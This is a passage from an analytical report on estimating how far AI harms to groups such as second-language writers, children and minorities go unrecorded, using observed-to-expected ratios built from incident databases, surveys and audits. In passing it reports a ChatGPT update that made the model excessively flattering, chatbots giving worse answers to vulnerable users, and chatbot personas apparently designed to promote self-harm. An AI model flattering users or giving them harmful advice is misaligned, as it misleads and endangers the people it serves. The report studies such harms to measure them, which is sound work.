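In real groups, extra harm will rarely offset lower recording as exactly as it does in group B, but it can still hide the under-recording, because with a transferred rate any extra harm raises the ratio. If the analyst investigates only groups with a relative ratio below 0.8, then B, which suffers twice as much harm as A, would be investigated only if its recording probability were below 4%, compared with A's 10%. If B suffered three times as much harm as A and had half its recording probability, B would have a relative ratio of 1.5 and appear to be the best-recorded group.

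Something similar has happened with fraud complaints. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, studied nine cases that US authorities had brought against companies, and used the companies' customer data to count victims whether or not they had complained. One case, Platinum, concerned a fraud against people who had applied for payday loans. Majority-Black zip codes had 2.85 times the national average number of victims per head but only 1.42 times the average number of complaints, so victims there were about half as likely as the average victim to complain. An analyst who had only the complaints and the national rate would have calculated a ratio of 1.42 and looked for under-reporting elsewhere.

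Not every case followed this pattern. In one about imposter scams, majority-Black zip codes had 2.2 times the average number of victims and 2.45 times the average number of complaints, so complaints per victim were slightly above average there. But across all nine cases, after adjusting for income, education and other differences between areas, Raval estimated that complaints per victim fall by 61% as the share of Black residents rises from zero to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents.

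Raval then used these estimates to reweight 2015 fraud complaints from across the country. Areas where nearly everyone was Black had only 30% to 40% more complaints per head than areas with no Black residents, but the implied rate of fraud was about 3.5 times as high. The 3.5 figure comes from scaling up the complaints, and it assumes that people complain about other frauds much as they did in the nine cases. Surveys of fraud victims also find that minorities suffer considerably more fraud.

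The Medicare figures on dementia followed the same pattern. Expected counts based on survey data showed a shortfall in recorded cases among Black beneficiaries, and calculating those counts from the recorded rate for White beneficiaries would have hidden it.

### What each kind of ratio needs

An absolute O/E ratio equals the recording probability only if the exposure and the expected rate are both right for the group and there are no false records. These conditions are demanding, but if they hold, the analyst can estimate how many harms are missing without a reference group. For example, Group B's 100 records and ratio of 0.05 imply 1,900 unrecorded harms.

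The relative ratio is unaffected by proportional errors that all groups share, because these cancel, as they did in the Medicare data. But it can't show how much harm went unrecorded.

Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, prove a related result. One of their examples is intimate partner violence, where the chance that a true case receives a diagnosis is only about 25% and varies between racial groups. Diagnosis data determine only the product of the probability that a patient is a victim and the probability that a victim gets a diagnosis. Doubling the first and halving the second would fit the data equally well. But the doubling applies to every group, so it cancels when researchers divide one group's estimated rate of violence by another's. They can work out how much more common the violence is in one group than another, even when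 they can't say how common it is in either. The method assumes that there are no false diagnoses, that every true case within a group has the same chance of a diagnosis, and that the same symptoms imply the same probability of violence in every group.

That comparison is missing for AI harms. Groups A and B have equal numbers of records per conversation, so the ratio between them is 1.0. If B suffers twice as much harm as A, dividing 1.0 by 2 shows that B's harms are half as likely to reach the database. This calculation doesn't require knowing how much harm either group suffers in absolute terms.

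### Conditions for reading a low ratio as under-reporting

O and E must count the same event. If E covers more than O, the ratio is too low. Suppose an audit counts every wrong dose a chatbot gives, while the database includes only those that caused injury. Suppose also that 10% of wrong doses for children cause injury, compared with 2% of those for adults. Even if injuries in both groups are equally likely to be recorded, the adults' ratio will be a fifth of the children's, because fewer of their wrong doses qualify. If O covers more than E, perhaps because the database also includes near misses, the ratio is too high and can hide under-reporting. A mismatch that affects every group in the same proportion does not change the relative ratio.

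Lasting harms need particular care because a count can cover new cases or existing ones. Brinks (2016), in *How to assess case-finding in chronic diseases*, simulated a population in which undiagnosed cases of a disease were increasing. Over ten years, the share of all 75-year-olds with undiagnosed disease rose from 8.4% to 9.8%. The proportion of existing cases that had a diagnosis stayed at 21%, so that measure did not show the increase. Brinks recommends measures based on new cases where the data allow. Emotional dependence on a companion chatbot would raise the same difficulty. If O counts the reports filed in 2026 and E counts everyone who was dependent at some point that year, the ratio is too low, and it is lowest for groups whose dependence lasts longest.

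The expected rates must be equally accurate across groups. As groups B and C show, an expected rate that is too low hides under-reporting, and one that is too high creates a false alarm. Checking the model against more records from the same source may not expose the error. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, explain why, using the example of software that reads chest X-rays. If doctors have missed disease in one group, and researchers train and test the software on those doctors' labels, biased software can appear equally accurate for every group. Fair software can appear less accurate for that group because it finds disease that the doctors didn't label.

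A model can also be wrong because the same warning signs mean different things in different groups. Shanmugam and Pierson simulated a condition whose symptoms were stronger evidence of it in the group where it was more common, and their method underestimated the difference between the groups. A model that predicts harm from a conversation's topic and length could fail in the same way. If medical questions lead to harm more often for people writing in a second language, E will be too low for them and their ratio too high.

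The analyst needs an accurate exposure figure for each group, because a figure that is too low makes E too small and the ratio too high. Researchers studying workplace deaths in North Carolina divide death certificate counts by census population figures. According to *Challenges with misclassification of American Indian/Alaska Native race and Hispanic ethnicity*, the census misses up to 11% of American Indian and Alaska Native people, though it may also count some people who discovered Native ancestry late in life. An 11% shortfall would make an O/E ratio 12% too high.

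Errors in AI exposure could be much larger. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting reports about one system from a defined population, such as everyone who applied to a certain bank for a loan. Existing incident databases mostly hold news events involving any AI system, so nobody knows how many people could have reported. The same paper describes an analysis of Reddit posts that found growing use of ChatGPT for therapy and companionship after May 2024, but measuring how common such use was would have required data from conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst assumes second-language writers have 10% of a chatbot's conversations because they are 10% of the population. If they really have 5%, E is twice what it should be and a well-recorded group looks badly under-reported. If they have 20%,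 E is half what it should be, which doubles the ratio and may hide a real problem.

Group membership must mean the same thing in O and E. *Life Expectancy of American Indian and Alaska Native Persons* (2025) linked Americans' answers to a census survey with their later death certificates. Of the people who had identified themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native and then died, only 59% had that race on the certificate. Some certificates gave that race for people who had not reported it, so the net undercount of the group's deaths was about a fifth. Official statistics put the group's mortality 5% above the US average, but it was 42% above when based on people's own account of their race. The certificates most often missed members of the group who died from heart disease and cancer, and less often missed those who died from violence, drugs and alcohol, so the size of the error depends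 on the kind of harm.

An incident report may not mention that the user was writing in a second language. If E comes from a survey that asked about language, the group's O will be too small and the analyst will mistake missing labels for under-reporting. The unlabeled records may also inflate the reference group's count. Suppose that 20 of group C's 50 records are counted under group A. C's ratio falls from 0.10 to 0.06 and A's rises from 0.10 to 0.12. C's ratio is now half of A's, although the database captured the two groups' harms equally well.

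False records must be rare or make up the same share of every group's records. False records raise the ratio, so they tend to hide under-reporting, especially for rare harms. Adding 20 false records to group A's 100 true ones raises its ratio from 0.10 to 0.12. If the harm were ten times rarer, with 100 cases and 10 true records, the same 20 false records would raise the ratio from 0.10 to 0.30.

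False records also make groups look more alike when their recorded rates are compared. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives an example with two groups of 5,000 people, in which 10% of one group and 5% of the other have an event. The records capture 90% of the events but also show an event for 5% of the people who had none. This gives the first group 450 true and 225 false records, and the second 225 true and about 238 false. The true risk in the first group is twice as high, but the recorded risk is only 1.46 times as high. The distortion is greater when events are rarer. Under a formula from Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, if true cases are 20 times as likely as other people to be recorded as cases, a true risk ratio of 2 appears as 1.66 when the lower-risk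 group's true risk is 10%, and as only 1.16 when it is 1%.

Ratios can still be compared between groups when false records make up the same share of each group's records, but equal numbers of false records per conversation aren't enough. If a third of the records in both A and C are false, both ratios are 0.15. Adding 50 false records to each group instead makes the ratios 0.15 for A and 0.20 for C, so C seems better recorded than A.

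### Why AI harms are prone to this

High harm can hide low recording only if the same people are both served worse by a system and less likely to report it. With AI, one cause can produce both. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that chatbots did worst for less educated people who were not native English speakers, and suggests that those who rely on them most may get the poorest answers. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, also found lower-quality answers to less fluent prompts across 34 models. People often turn to AI for a skill they lack, and without that skill it is hard to tell that the answer is wrong.

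People can miss such errors completely. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 visitors to a Washington museum to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps and find a lost item. Visitors saw her messages in Spanish with an English translation, and two of the four translations contained errors. People with good Spanish noticed the errors, but people with none did not notice any kind, including clumsy English that English speakers had spotted when the researchers tested the materials. Misleading translations also led people with little or no Spanish to pick the wrong place more often. Only 63 visitors had no Spanish, and little was at stake. But these visitors learned after each choice whether it was right, while the mother in Ohio gets no such feedback about the dose.

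Even an obvious harm may go unreported. Raval compared frauds that cost victims less than about $110 with frauds that cost them more than $2,000, which are hard to overlook. Among the larger frauds, complaints per victim still fell steeply as the share of Black or Hispanic residents rose, so failing to notice the fraud can't be the whole explanation. Raval suspects that a weaker sense of belonging to mainstream society contributes. Language is a less certain explanation. The estimates are imprecise, but in areas where half the residents were born abroad, complaints per victim seemed to rise with the Hispanic share, so an analyst shouldn't assume that second-language speakers always report least.

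Harms also attract less attention when they affect only a few people. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT excessively flattering, users complained online and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. In their paper on aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues point out that this failure seemed to affect everyone and led to funny or alarming posts, whereas a fault that affects only a small group may never lead to a popular post. Slow harms are also hard to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that growing dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion rarely produces a single event to report.

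The size of these differences is unknown for AI. City services suggest that reporting can differ greatly even for visible hazards. Liu and colleagues found that residents of downtown Manhattan reported comparable street-tree problems at three times the rate of residents of Queens. If AI reports varied as much, a group could suffer three times the reference group's harm and still have a relative ratio of 1 under a transferred rate. Fluency has a smaller measured effect on answers. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, one extra point on a four-point scale for an aspect of fluency raised answer quality by only 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, though average quality is a poor guide to how often answers are dangerous.

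Wrongly flagging group C is easier to correct than missing the under-reporting in group B. An audit of the system for group C would find less harm than expected, and the analyst would withdraw the alarm. Group B's ratio of 1.0 gives nobody a reason to do an audit, so that mistake can last indefinitely. Transferring a rate is the easiest way to produce an expected count, since it takes only the database and some usage figures. But a ratio near 1 calculated this way is not evidence that a group's harms are reaching the database.

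## Counting recorded harms by group

The ratio is useful only if the observed count, O, covers the same events and people as the expected count. To get O from existing records, the analyst has to decide what counts as one harm, which records to search and whose harm each record describes. Any of these decisions can change a group's O severalfold.

### Writing the question

"Do chatbots harm people who write in a second language?" is too vague to count. It leaves open which conversations matter, what the harm is and over what period. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a template called SORT, which stands for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. They adapted it from one that doctors use to frame clinical questions. A usable version might read:

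> Among US adults whose first language is not English (subject) who ask a chatbot in English how much non-prescription medicine to give a child (opportunity), how many per calendar year (timeframe) give more than the label allows because of the answer (risk event)?

The group goes in the subject slot. To get the reference group's observed count (O), the analyst changes only the subject, to adults whose first language is English.

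A question can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help. Few database entries would match it fully, but many would match in part, such as an adult's death or a teenager's attempt. They had a language model judge whether each database entry matched the subject and the risk event, and told it to answer "indeterminate" when in doubt. Full matches give a lower bound for the count, and adding partial matches gives an upper bound. A story about a child's overdose that omits the mother's first language matches the risk event but is indeterminate on the subject, so it counts only toward the upper bound.

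Even people who read the same entry can disagree about the subject. Mengesha and colleagues had three or four people rate a sample of entries on each of two topics, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. For chatbots, agreement was 0.87 on whether an entry matched the risk event but only 0.51 on whether it matched the subject. For injuries from autonomous vehicles, the scores were 0.80 and 0.67. The test was tiny, but the raters agreed less about the subject on both topics, and a count by group depends on that judgement.

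### Reports, incidents or people

The AI Incident Database groups news articles and other documents about the same event under one incident. The copy downloaded in March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) held 4,743 reports on 962 incidents, with 1 to 58 reports per incident.

Two cases of fake nude images show how much the unit of counting matters. The AI Incident Database has 57 reports about female students at Westfield High School in New Jersey, and five about a teenager who reportedly made such images of 50 girls at Bacchus Marsh Grammar School in Australia. The American case is about 11 times as large as the Australian one when measured by reports, but each counts as one incident. Counting the people harmed would add 50 to the total for the Australian case alone.

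Reports are the worst unit for O because they mostly measure press interest. Incidents are better, but counting them understates harms that affect many people at once. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors had to choose between one entry for the whole scandal and one for each family. If E is the number of families the algorithm wrongly flagged and O is a single incident, the ratio will be close to zero, even though the scandal is one of the best-known AI failures in Europe. Groups harmed mainly by the decisions of large institutions will therefore look less well recorded than groups whose members are harmed one at a time.

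Repeated failures cause a similar problem. Paeth and colleagues describe a proposal to file later cases as "variants" of a known incident if they have the same cause, involve the same system and do similar harm. This would save editors a lot of work, but if they filed 99 later dosage errors as variants of the first, an analyst who counted only incidents would get an O of 1 instead of 100.

People are the natural unit because E usually counts harms to people. However, many entries give no number of victims, and a few give very large ones. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm, and estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the entries described individuals, but nearly all of the estimated harms came from two others, an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs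 of suicidal thoughts and an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm.

Entries like these shouldn't go into O. Nobody reported those thousands of harms one by one, and OpenAI's figure is an estimate of how common a problem is, so it belongs in E. Putting it in O would make almost every harm look recorded. It is safer to count only people whose own cases appear in the records and to list the broader entries separately.

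### What the news catalogues contain

Volunteers and editors compile the AI Incident Database from submissions, most of them news articles. It had 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now classifies 1,600 incidents from it. Mengesha and colleagues examined 5,866 submissions and found that only 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of them, or 84%, while an unknown number of anonymous people had made the rest. Most contributors said they just submit articles they come across, though some run keyword searches or use translation software to cover foreign news. According to Richards and colleagues, a few people have submitted hundreds of reports each, and the most active are current or former editors.

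O therefore depends on what a few people read. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton, one of the editors, describes adding 109 incidents between February and April 2026, many of them older events that the database had missed. Atherton had been searching news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and elsewhere in southeastern Europe. Such searches are a good way to find missing harms, but they can change O for past years. An analyst who counted 2024 incidents among Serbian speakers in January 2026 and again in May could get a higher O the second time, although neither the harms nor the victims' willingness to report them had changed. Mengesha and colleagues wait three months after a period ends before counting, which allows for slow news coverage but not for an editor who finds a case two years later. Analysts should date incidents by when they happened, save the version of the database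 they used and check where the editors had recently been looking.

The OECD's monitor is much larger because it is largely automated. It takes clusters of articles from a news platform, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated stories. In mid-2026 it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The system groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may file a later article about the same event as a new incident. A family's case could enter once when a child dies, again when the parents sue and a third time when the company settles. Families who can afford a lawyer generate more of this later coverage, which would inflate O for groups that are already the best recorded.

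The monitor also picks up articles about general trends. Mengesha and colleagues counted four individual harms among its 77 matching entries for 2025, and one among its eight for 2024. The number of matching entries rose almost tenfold, but it mostly measures news coverage rather than recorded harm.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged these two catalogues with a third, the AIAAIC repository, and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The counts become much smaller when divided by year, type of harm and group. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) breaks down data from MIT's tracker and lists 567 incidents involving malicious actors but only 42 in human-computer interaction, the category for problems such as relying too heavily on a chatbot. If those 42 are spread over several years and half a dozen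 groups, most groups have one or none in a given year.

### Registers and mandatory reports

Harms are easier to count from a register of individual reports about a known type of system. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which automated driving was on within 30 seconds of impact and the outcome met set criteria, such as an airbag going off or someone needing hospital treatment. Mengesha and colleagues took 537 crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025 from this register. It has duplicates too, because several companies may report the same crash, but a crash doesn't need press coverage to be included. The criteria specifically include collisions with one group of victims, vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists.

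Nothing comparable exists for chatbot advice. The single-system reporting scheme that Dai, Raji and colleagues propose would come closest. Its form could include a standard question for everyone about their first language, which is impossible in a catalogue compiled from news reports.

Several laws now require companies to report AI incidents, but they are of little help to an outside analyst.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What companies must report | Must anyone publish the reports? |
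|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties for standalone systems postponed to December 2027 | Serious incidents, to national authorities | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control, at a few frontier developers | No |
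| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No |

*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) describes the amending regulation behind the postponement in the first row. It is unclear whether the regulation also postponed the duty to report incidents. The authorities don't seem to have a full count of incidents even for general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a news report that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had and where these affected the EU. The answers may show which countries were affected, but they probably won't show which users were.

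According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the EU's reporting rules lack fields that would identify harms to children. The paper recommends recording the child's age band and whether the child was using the system. An extra field would make little difference in California and New York, because the reporting threshold there is so high that the observed count (O) for most groups would be zero every year. A harm such as a double dose of painkiller would fall far below it.

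Companies rarely volunteer the information either. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the involved companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

### Deciding whose harm it was

The AI Incident Database lets contributors describe the harmed party in their own words, which produces overlapping labels. Its pages for *Adolescent girls* and *Women and girls* both include the Westfield case, while a separate page for *teenage girls* lists a British girl's suicide that a judge linked to content on Instagram. An analyst would miss cases by searching for only one label and count some twice by adding up all three. Merging the labels by hand avoids both errors.

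Cases are harder to handle when nobody mentioned the group because it didn't seem relevant. Richards and colleagues sorted victims into categories they devised, including one for vulnerable people harmed because of a protected characteristic. *AI for All* (2024) presents a decision tree for identifying incidents related to diversity and inclusion by checking whether bias played a part. Both approaches suit studies of discrimination but are too narrow for O. An audit of dosage advice counts every dangerous answer given to a second-language writer, whatever caused it, so O must also include every such case. The mother in Ohio belongs in the count even if the chatbot would have made the same mistake with anyone.

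Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) made the largest attempt to identify victims' groups, in *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*. They used a language model to read 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database and extracted 1,513 harmed subjects with their age, race, gender, class, political identity and other characteristics. They put the accuracy at 98%, but a model can only extract what a report contains, so it could be this accurate and still miss most of the characteristics that journalists leave out. The subjects can't all be individuals, because there are only about 1.3 per incident and the Bacchus Marsh case alone involved 50 girls.

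Bogucka and colleagues conclude that harm is "amplified up to three times" for adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites. One way to get such a figure is to compare how often two characteristics occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 harmed subjects are adolescents and 30% are female. If the two characteristics were unrelated, we would expect 60 adolescent girls. If there are 180, the combination is three times as common as expected.

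This would be a kind of observed-to-expected ratio, but both numbers would come from the same incident records. It would show that girls make up an unusually large share of the adolescents in the database. Without exposure figures, it can't show that an adolescent girl is three times as likely to come to harm, and it doesn't measure harms that never reached the database. The count for political elites calls for similar caution, because fake videos of politicians may well be common but are also far more likely to make the news than fake videos of private citizens.

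### Children as a test case

Children should be one of the easier groups to count, because journalists who write about a harmed child nearly always mention the child's age. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* took 1,143 of its 1,331 incidents from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Each incident had to involve at least one person under 18 who had plausibly suffered harm or been at credible risk of it.

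The total still can't serve as O for children who use AI. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the incidents, a third of the collection, and many of the victims in such cases never used the system. At a school in Almendralejo in Spain, for instance, students used an app to turn ordinary photos of their classmates into nude images. For those girls, exposure means being in a photo that somebody else can upload, so hours spent with chatbots would be the wrong basis for E. The study did not code country or whether the harmed child was a user, someone depicted or a bystander, though it recommends that later work code the child's role. Comparing children in Spain with children in Vietnam, or child users with adult users, would require going back to the original reports.

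None of the incidents includes a child's own account, so O for children counts only the harms that adults noticed and thought worth reporting. A 15-year-old who has quietly stopped seeing friends because a companion chatbot is easier company may not appear in any adult's account.

Sometimes the user and the victim belong to different groups. In the Ohio case, the mother wrote the question and the child swallowed the medicine. If E comes from conversations sorted by the writer's first language, O must be sorted the same way. A database that labels only the harmed party would list the case under children and omit the mother's first language, Vietnamese.

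### How missing labels lower a ratio

The way an analyst handles unlabelled cases determines how much missing labels distort the comparison. In an invented example, a database holds 100 of 1,000 dosage errors among people who write in their first language and 20 of 200 among people who write in a second language, so the true ratio is 0.10 for both groups. But the analyst can tell which group the person belongs to in only 80% of the first-language cases and 40% of the second-language cases. That leaves 80 cases labelled as first-language, 8 labelled as second-language and 32 unlabelled.

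| What the analyst does with the 32 cases | First-language O (O/E) | Second-language O (O/E) | Relative O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the true language | 100 (0.10) | 20 (0.10) | 1.0 |
| Leaves them out | 80 (0.08) | 8 (0.04) | 0.5 |
| Counts them as first-language | 112 (0.11) | 8 (0.04) | 0.36 |
| Counts them as second-language | 80 (0.08) | 40 (0.20) | 2.5 |

Leaving the unlabelled cases out makes second-language writers' harms look half as well recorded as the reference group's. Counting everyone as a first-language writer unless a report says otherwise, which is easy to do without noticing, lowers the relative ratio further. Dividing the 32 unlabelled cases in the same proportions as the labelled ones leaves the ratio at exactly 0.5, because it assumes that labels are missing equally often in both groups. If they were, leaving the unlabelled cases out would not have distorted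 the ratio.

The last two rows of the table give the range consistent with the records, from 0.36 to 2.5. An analyst who publishes only the 0.5 hides how little can be concluded from the data. To narrow the range, the analyst could pick half of the unlabelled cases at random and find out the language by reading court documents or contacting the reporter. If 6 of those 16 involved second-language writers, the best estimate for all 32 would be 12, which brings O back to 20. The estimate would be rough with so few cases, but it would be based on evidence about the missing labels.

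### Which sources can support a count by group

News catalogues can give a rough observed count (O) for groups that journalists routinely identify, such as children or politicians, if the news covers the harm often enough to yield more than a handful of cases. The analyst would have to remove duplicates and trend stories, separate users from other victims, and treat the result as a minimum. News reports are likely to omit first language, education and income too often to support a count by these traits, and a low ratio could easily result from how journalists write.

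Regulators could use mandatory reports to count harms by group better if the forms collected details about the people affected and the law covered ordinary injuries. At present, outsiders can't see the reports, and most dosage errors wouldn't be in them.

The most promising source for a group such as second-language writers is a register of complaints about a single system. Few outsiders have access to one, but a chatbot's developer presumably receives complaints and can often link them to the relevant conversations. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that voluntary databases usually omit sensitive material such as this, and recommend that developers keep activity logs and give investigators access on request. With the logs, an analyst could use one rule to classify the language background of both the people who complained and everyone else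 who asked about medicines, so that the group would be defined the same way in O and E. The rule would misclassify some fluent second-language writers, and the company would have to let someone else check a count that might embarrass it. Even so, an analyst could learn more about these users from a few hundred complaints with a language label than from 9,000 news incidents without one.

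## Building the expected count

An analyst calculates E by multiplying a group's exposure by a rate of harm, so the first step is to find out how much each group uses the system. For American adults, the best recent figures by race come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people in February 2026.

| Share of US adults who use chatbots | At all | Daily | For medical advice | For emotional support |
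|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 46% | 20% | 18% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 49% | 26% | 23% | 13% |
| Black | 49% | 24% | 21% | 15% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 70% | 47% | 39% | 17% |

Which column to use depends on the harm. Black and White adults are about equally likely to use chatbots, but Black adults are twice as likely to use them for emotional support. If an analyst studying bad replies to people in distress took exposure from the first column, they would underestimate E for Black adults by about half relative to E for White adults.

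These figures count people, but harm also depends on how many conversations each person has. Of the chatbot users Pew Research Center surveyed, 8% use chatbots almost constantly and 31% use them less than several times a week. The samples of minority groups are also small. With 505 Black respondents, the true share who get medical advice from chatbots could easily be 17% or 25% instead of 21%, which would change E by about a fifth. The figures for Asian adults leave out people who speak little English, who may be the most likely to phrase questions in ways a chatbot misreads. The cumulative response rate, counting everyone invited since the recruitment stage, was 3%. The researchers weight the answers by age, education, race and frequency of internet use, but people who agree to join a survey panel may still differ from others in how they use AI.

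Exposure figures also go out of date quickly. According to Pew Research Center, the share of people aged 65 and over who use ChatGPT rose from 10% to 19% between 2025 and 2026, while the share among adults under 30 rose only from 58% to 61%. A change in the question may explain some of the increase. Even so, using the 2025 figures for 2026 incidents could make E far too small for older people while hardly affecting it for adults under 30.

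Developers can count messages directly, but they publish few breakdowns. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users mainly use a language other than English. OpenAI classifies each user by the language they use in the largest share of their messages, so the mother in Ohio, who writes to the chatbot in English, would count as an English user. The figure doesn't measure how many people write English as a second language.

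OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, breaks usage down by age, country, US state and whether a user's first name is typically masculine or feminine. It has no figures by race, education or disability. The data cover only personal accounts, and the age groups include only users who gave their age. The release gives shares of messages, not totals, so an analyst needs another source for the total number of messages. In the first version of the data, OpenAI combined health questions with tutoring and creative ideas in a category called "practical guidance", which is too broad for a study of medicine doses.

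OpenAI leaves users under 18 out of these figures, so an analyst has to use surveys of teenagers for that group. One such survey, also by Pew and summarised by Dataconomy, found that 36% of US teenagers do not use chatbots and that 68% of Black and Hispanic teenagers use them.

Exposure is easier to count when a system makes decisions about people. A lender's or employer's decision log has an entry for every applicant, although outsiders rarely see it and it may not record who has a disability. A survey can partly replace the log. In the American Foundation for the Blind's study *The AI Quagmire* (2026), the same share of job seekers with and without disabilities, 42%, had taken an automated test or interview.

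### Four estimates for the same group

There are four main ways to get the rate of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who write English as a second language ask a chatbot 100,000 questions a year about children's medicine doses, and first-language writers ask a million. A database records 20 harmful dosage errors for the second-language writers and 100 for the first-language writers.

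| Source of the rate | E for second-language writers | O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group's records | 100,000 questions × 100 records per million = 10 | 2.0 |
| Audit | 100,000 questions × 4% wrong × 5% of those harmful = 200 | 0.10 |
| Survey | 50,000 people × 0.1% who say a wrong dose made their child ill = 50 | 0.40 |
| Log review | 100,000 questions × 12 harms per 10,000 conversations reviewed = 120 | 0.17 |

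The 20 records look like twice as many as there should be or a tenth as many, depending on where the rate comes from.

### Transferring the reference group's rate

E = group's exposure × (reference group's records ÷ reference group's exposure)

A transferred rate gives the wrong expected count when the two groups suffer harm at different rates, as in the invented example of groups B and C. Equal rates are a reasonable assumption for a few harms. For example, if a fault exposed the private chats of randomly chosen accounts, it would affect about the same share of accounts in every group.

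The closest published calculation may be one for insurers. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) plot the ratio of an incident index to a usage index for frontier AI as a whole. They also test how much the result depends on any one or two components of the indexes, a useful precaution when the usage data are patchy. Calculating the ratio separately for each user group would give recorded incidents per unit of use, but it would still be unclear whether differences between groups came from harm or from recording.

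### Auditing the system

E = group's exposure × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm

Auditors usually ask a system the same questions in different forms, so that any difference in the answers comes from the form. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) did this with three language models and several varieties of American English. It measured how often a model that had answered a question correctly in standard American English got it wrong in another variety.

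| Share of these questions answered wrongly (lowest to highest of three models) | Yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) | Science questions (SciQ) | Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | 3.3–6.1% | 0.4–0.8% | 4.8–10.7% |
| Appalachian English | 5.2–8.0% | 0.8–1.9% | 6.2–13.2% |
| Southern English | 5.2–9.9% | 0.9–1.6% | 7.4–16.9% |

All the models did worse in all three varieties, but how much worse depends heavily on the questions. For Southern English, the drop was roughly ten times as large on MMLU as on SciQ. An analyst therefore can't apply a failure rate from a science quiz to questions about medicine doses.

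These percentages can't go straight into the formula for E either. The audit kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English, so the failure rate for standard English is zero by design. This selection also leaves out questions that the model got wrong in standard English but right in the other variety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly in standard English. In Southern English, it gets 64 of those 800 (8%) wrong but 30 of the other 200 right, for a total of 234 wrong answers instead of 200. The analyst needs the failure rates over all 1,000 questions, which are 23.4% for Southern English and 20% for standard English. The gap between them is much smaller than the gap between 8% and zero.

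Benchmarks also test a bare model, while most people use a product built around one, with its own instructions, search tools and safety filters. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes how to test the finished product for worse service to speakers of some dialects, and tries the method on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. The auditor only needs to send the chatbot questions, so outsiders can do it without the company's help. An auditor could test dosage advice in the same way, ideally with real questions from second-language writers, because rewritten benchmark questions change only the wording, and a group may also ask about different medicines or leave out different details.

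The chance that a failure causes harm is usually the least reliable number in the formula. An audit covers only the chatbot's answers, so it can't show whether a parent gave the dose. The chance probably also varies between groups, since people who struggle with a language are less able to spot a bad answer in it. In the invented example, the audit finds wrong doses in 4% of answers to second-language writers and 2% of answers to first-language writers. If 5% of wrong doses cause harm in both groups, E is 200 for second-language writers and 1,000 for first-language writers, and both O/E ratios are 0.10, which suggests equal recording. But if 8% of wrong doses cause harm among second-language writers, E for that group is 320 and its ratio is 0.06, so its harms would appear substantially under-reported compared with those of first-language writers. Analysts could estimate the chance of harm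 from calls to poison centres or by following up a sample of parents.

Audits need repeating as systems change. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use performance tests to help set prices, because AI changes too fast for records of past claims to remain a good guide. Old audits go out of date for the same reason. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired response in about 60% of difficult conversations about self-harm in July 2025, but only about 8% in October. If the October rate still held in December, an analyst who used the July rate for that month would make E more than seven times too large.

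### Asking people about harm

E = people in the group × share who report the harm × harms per person affected

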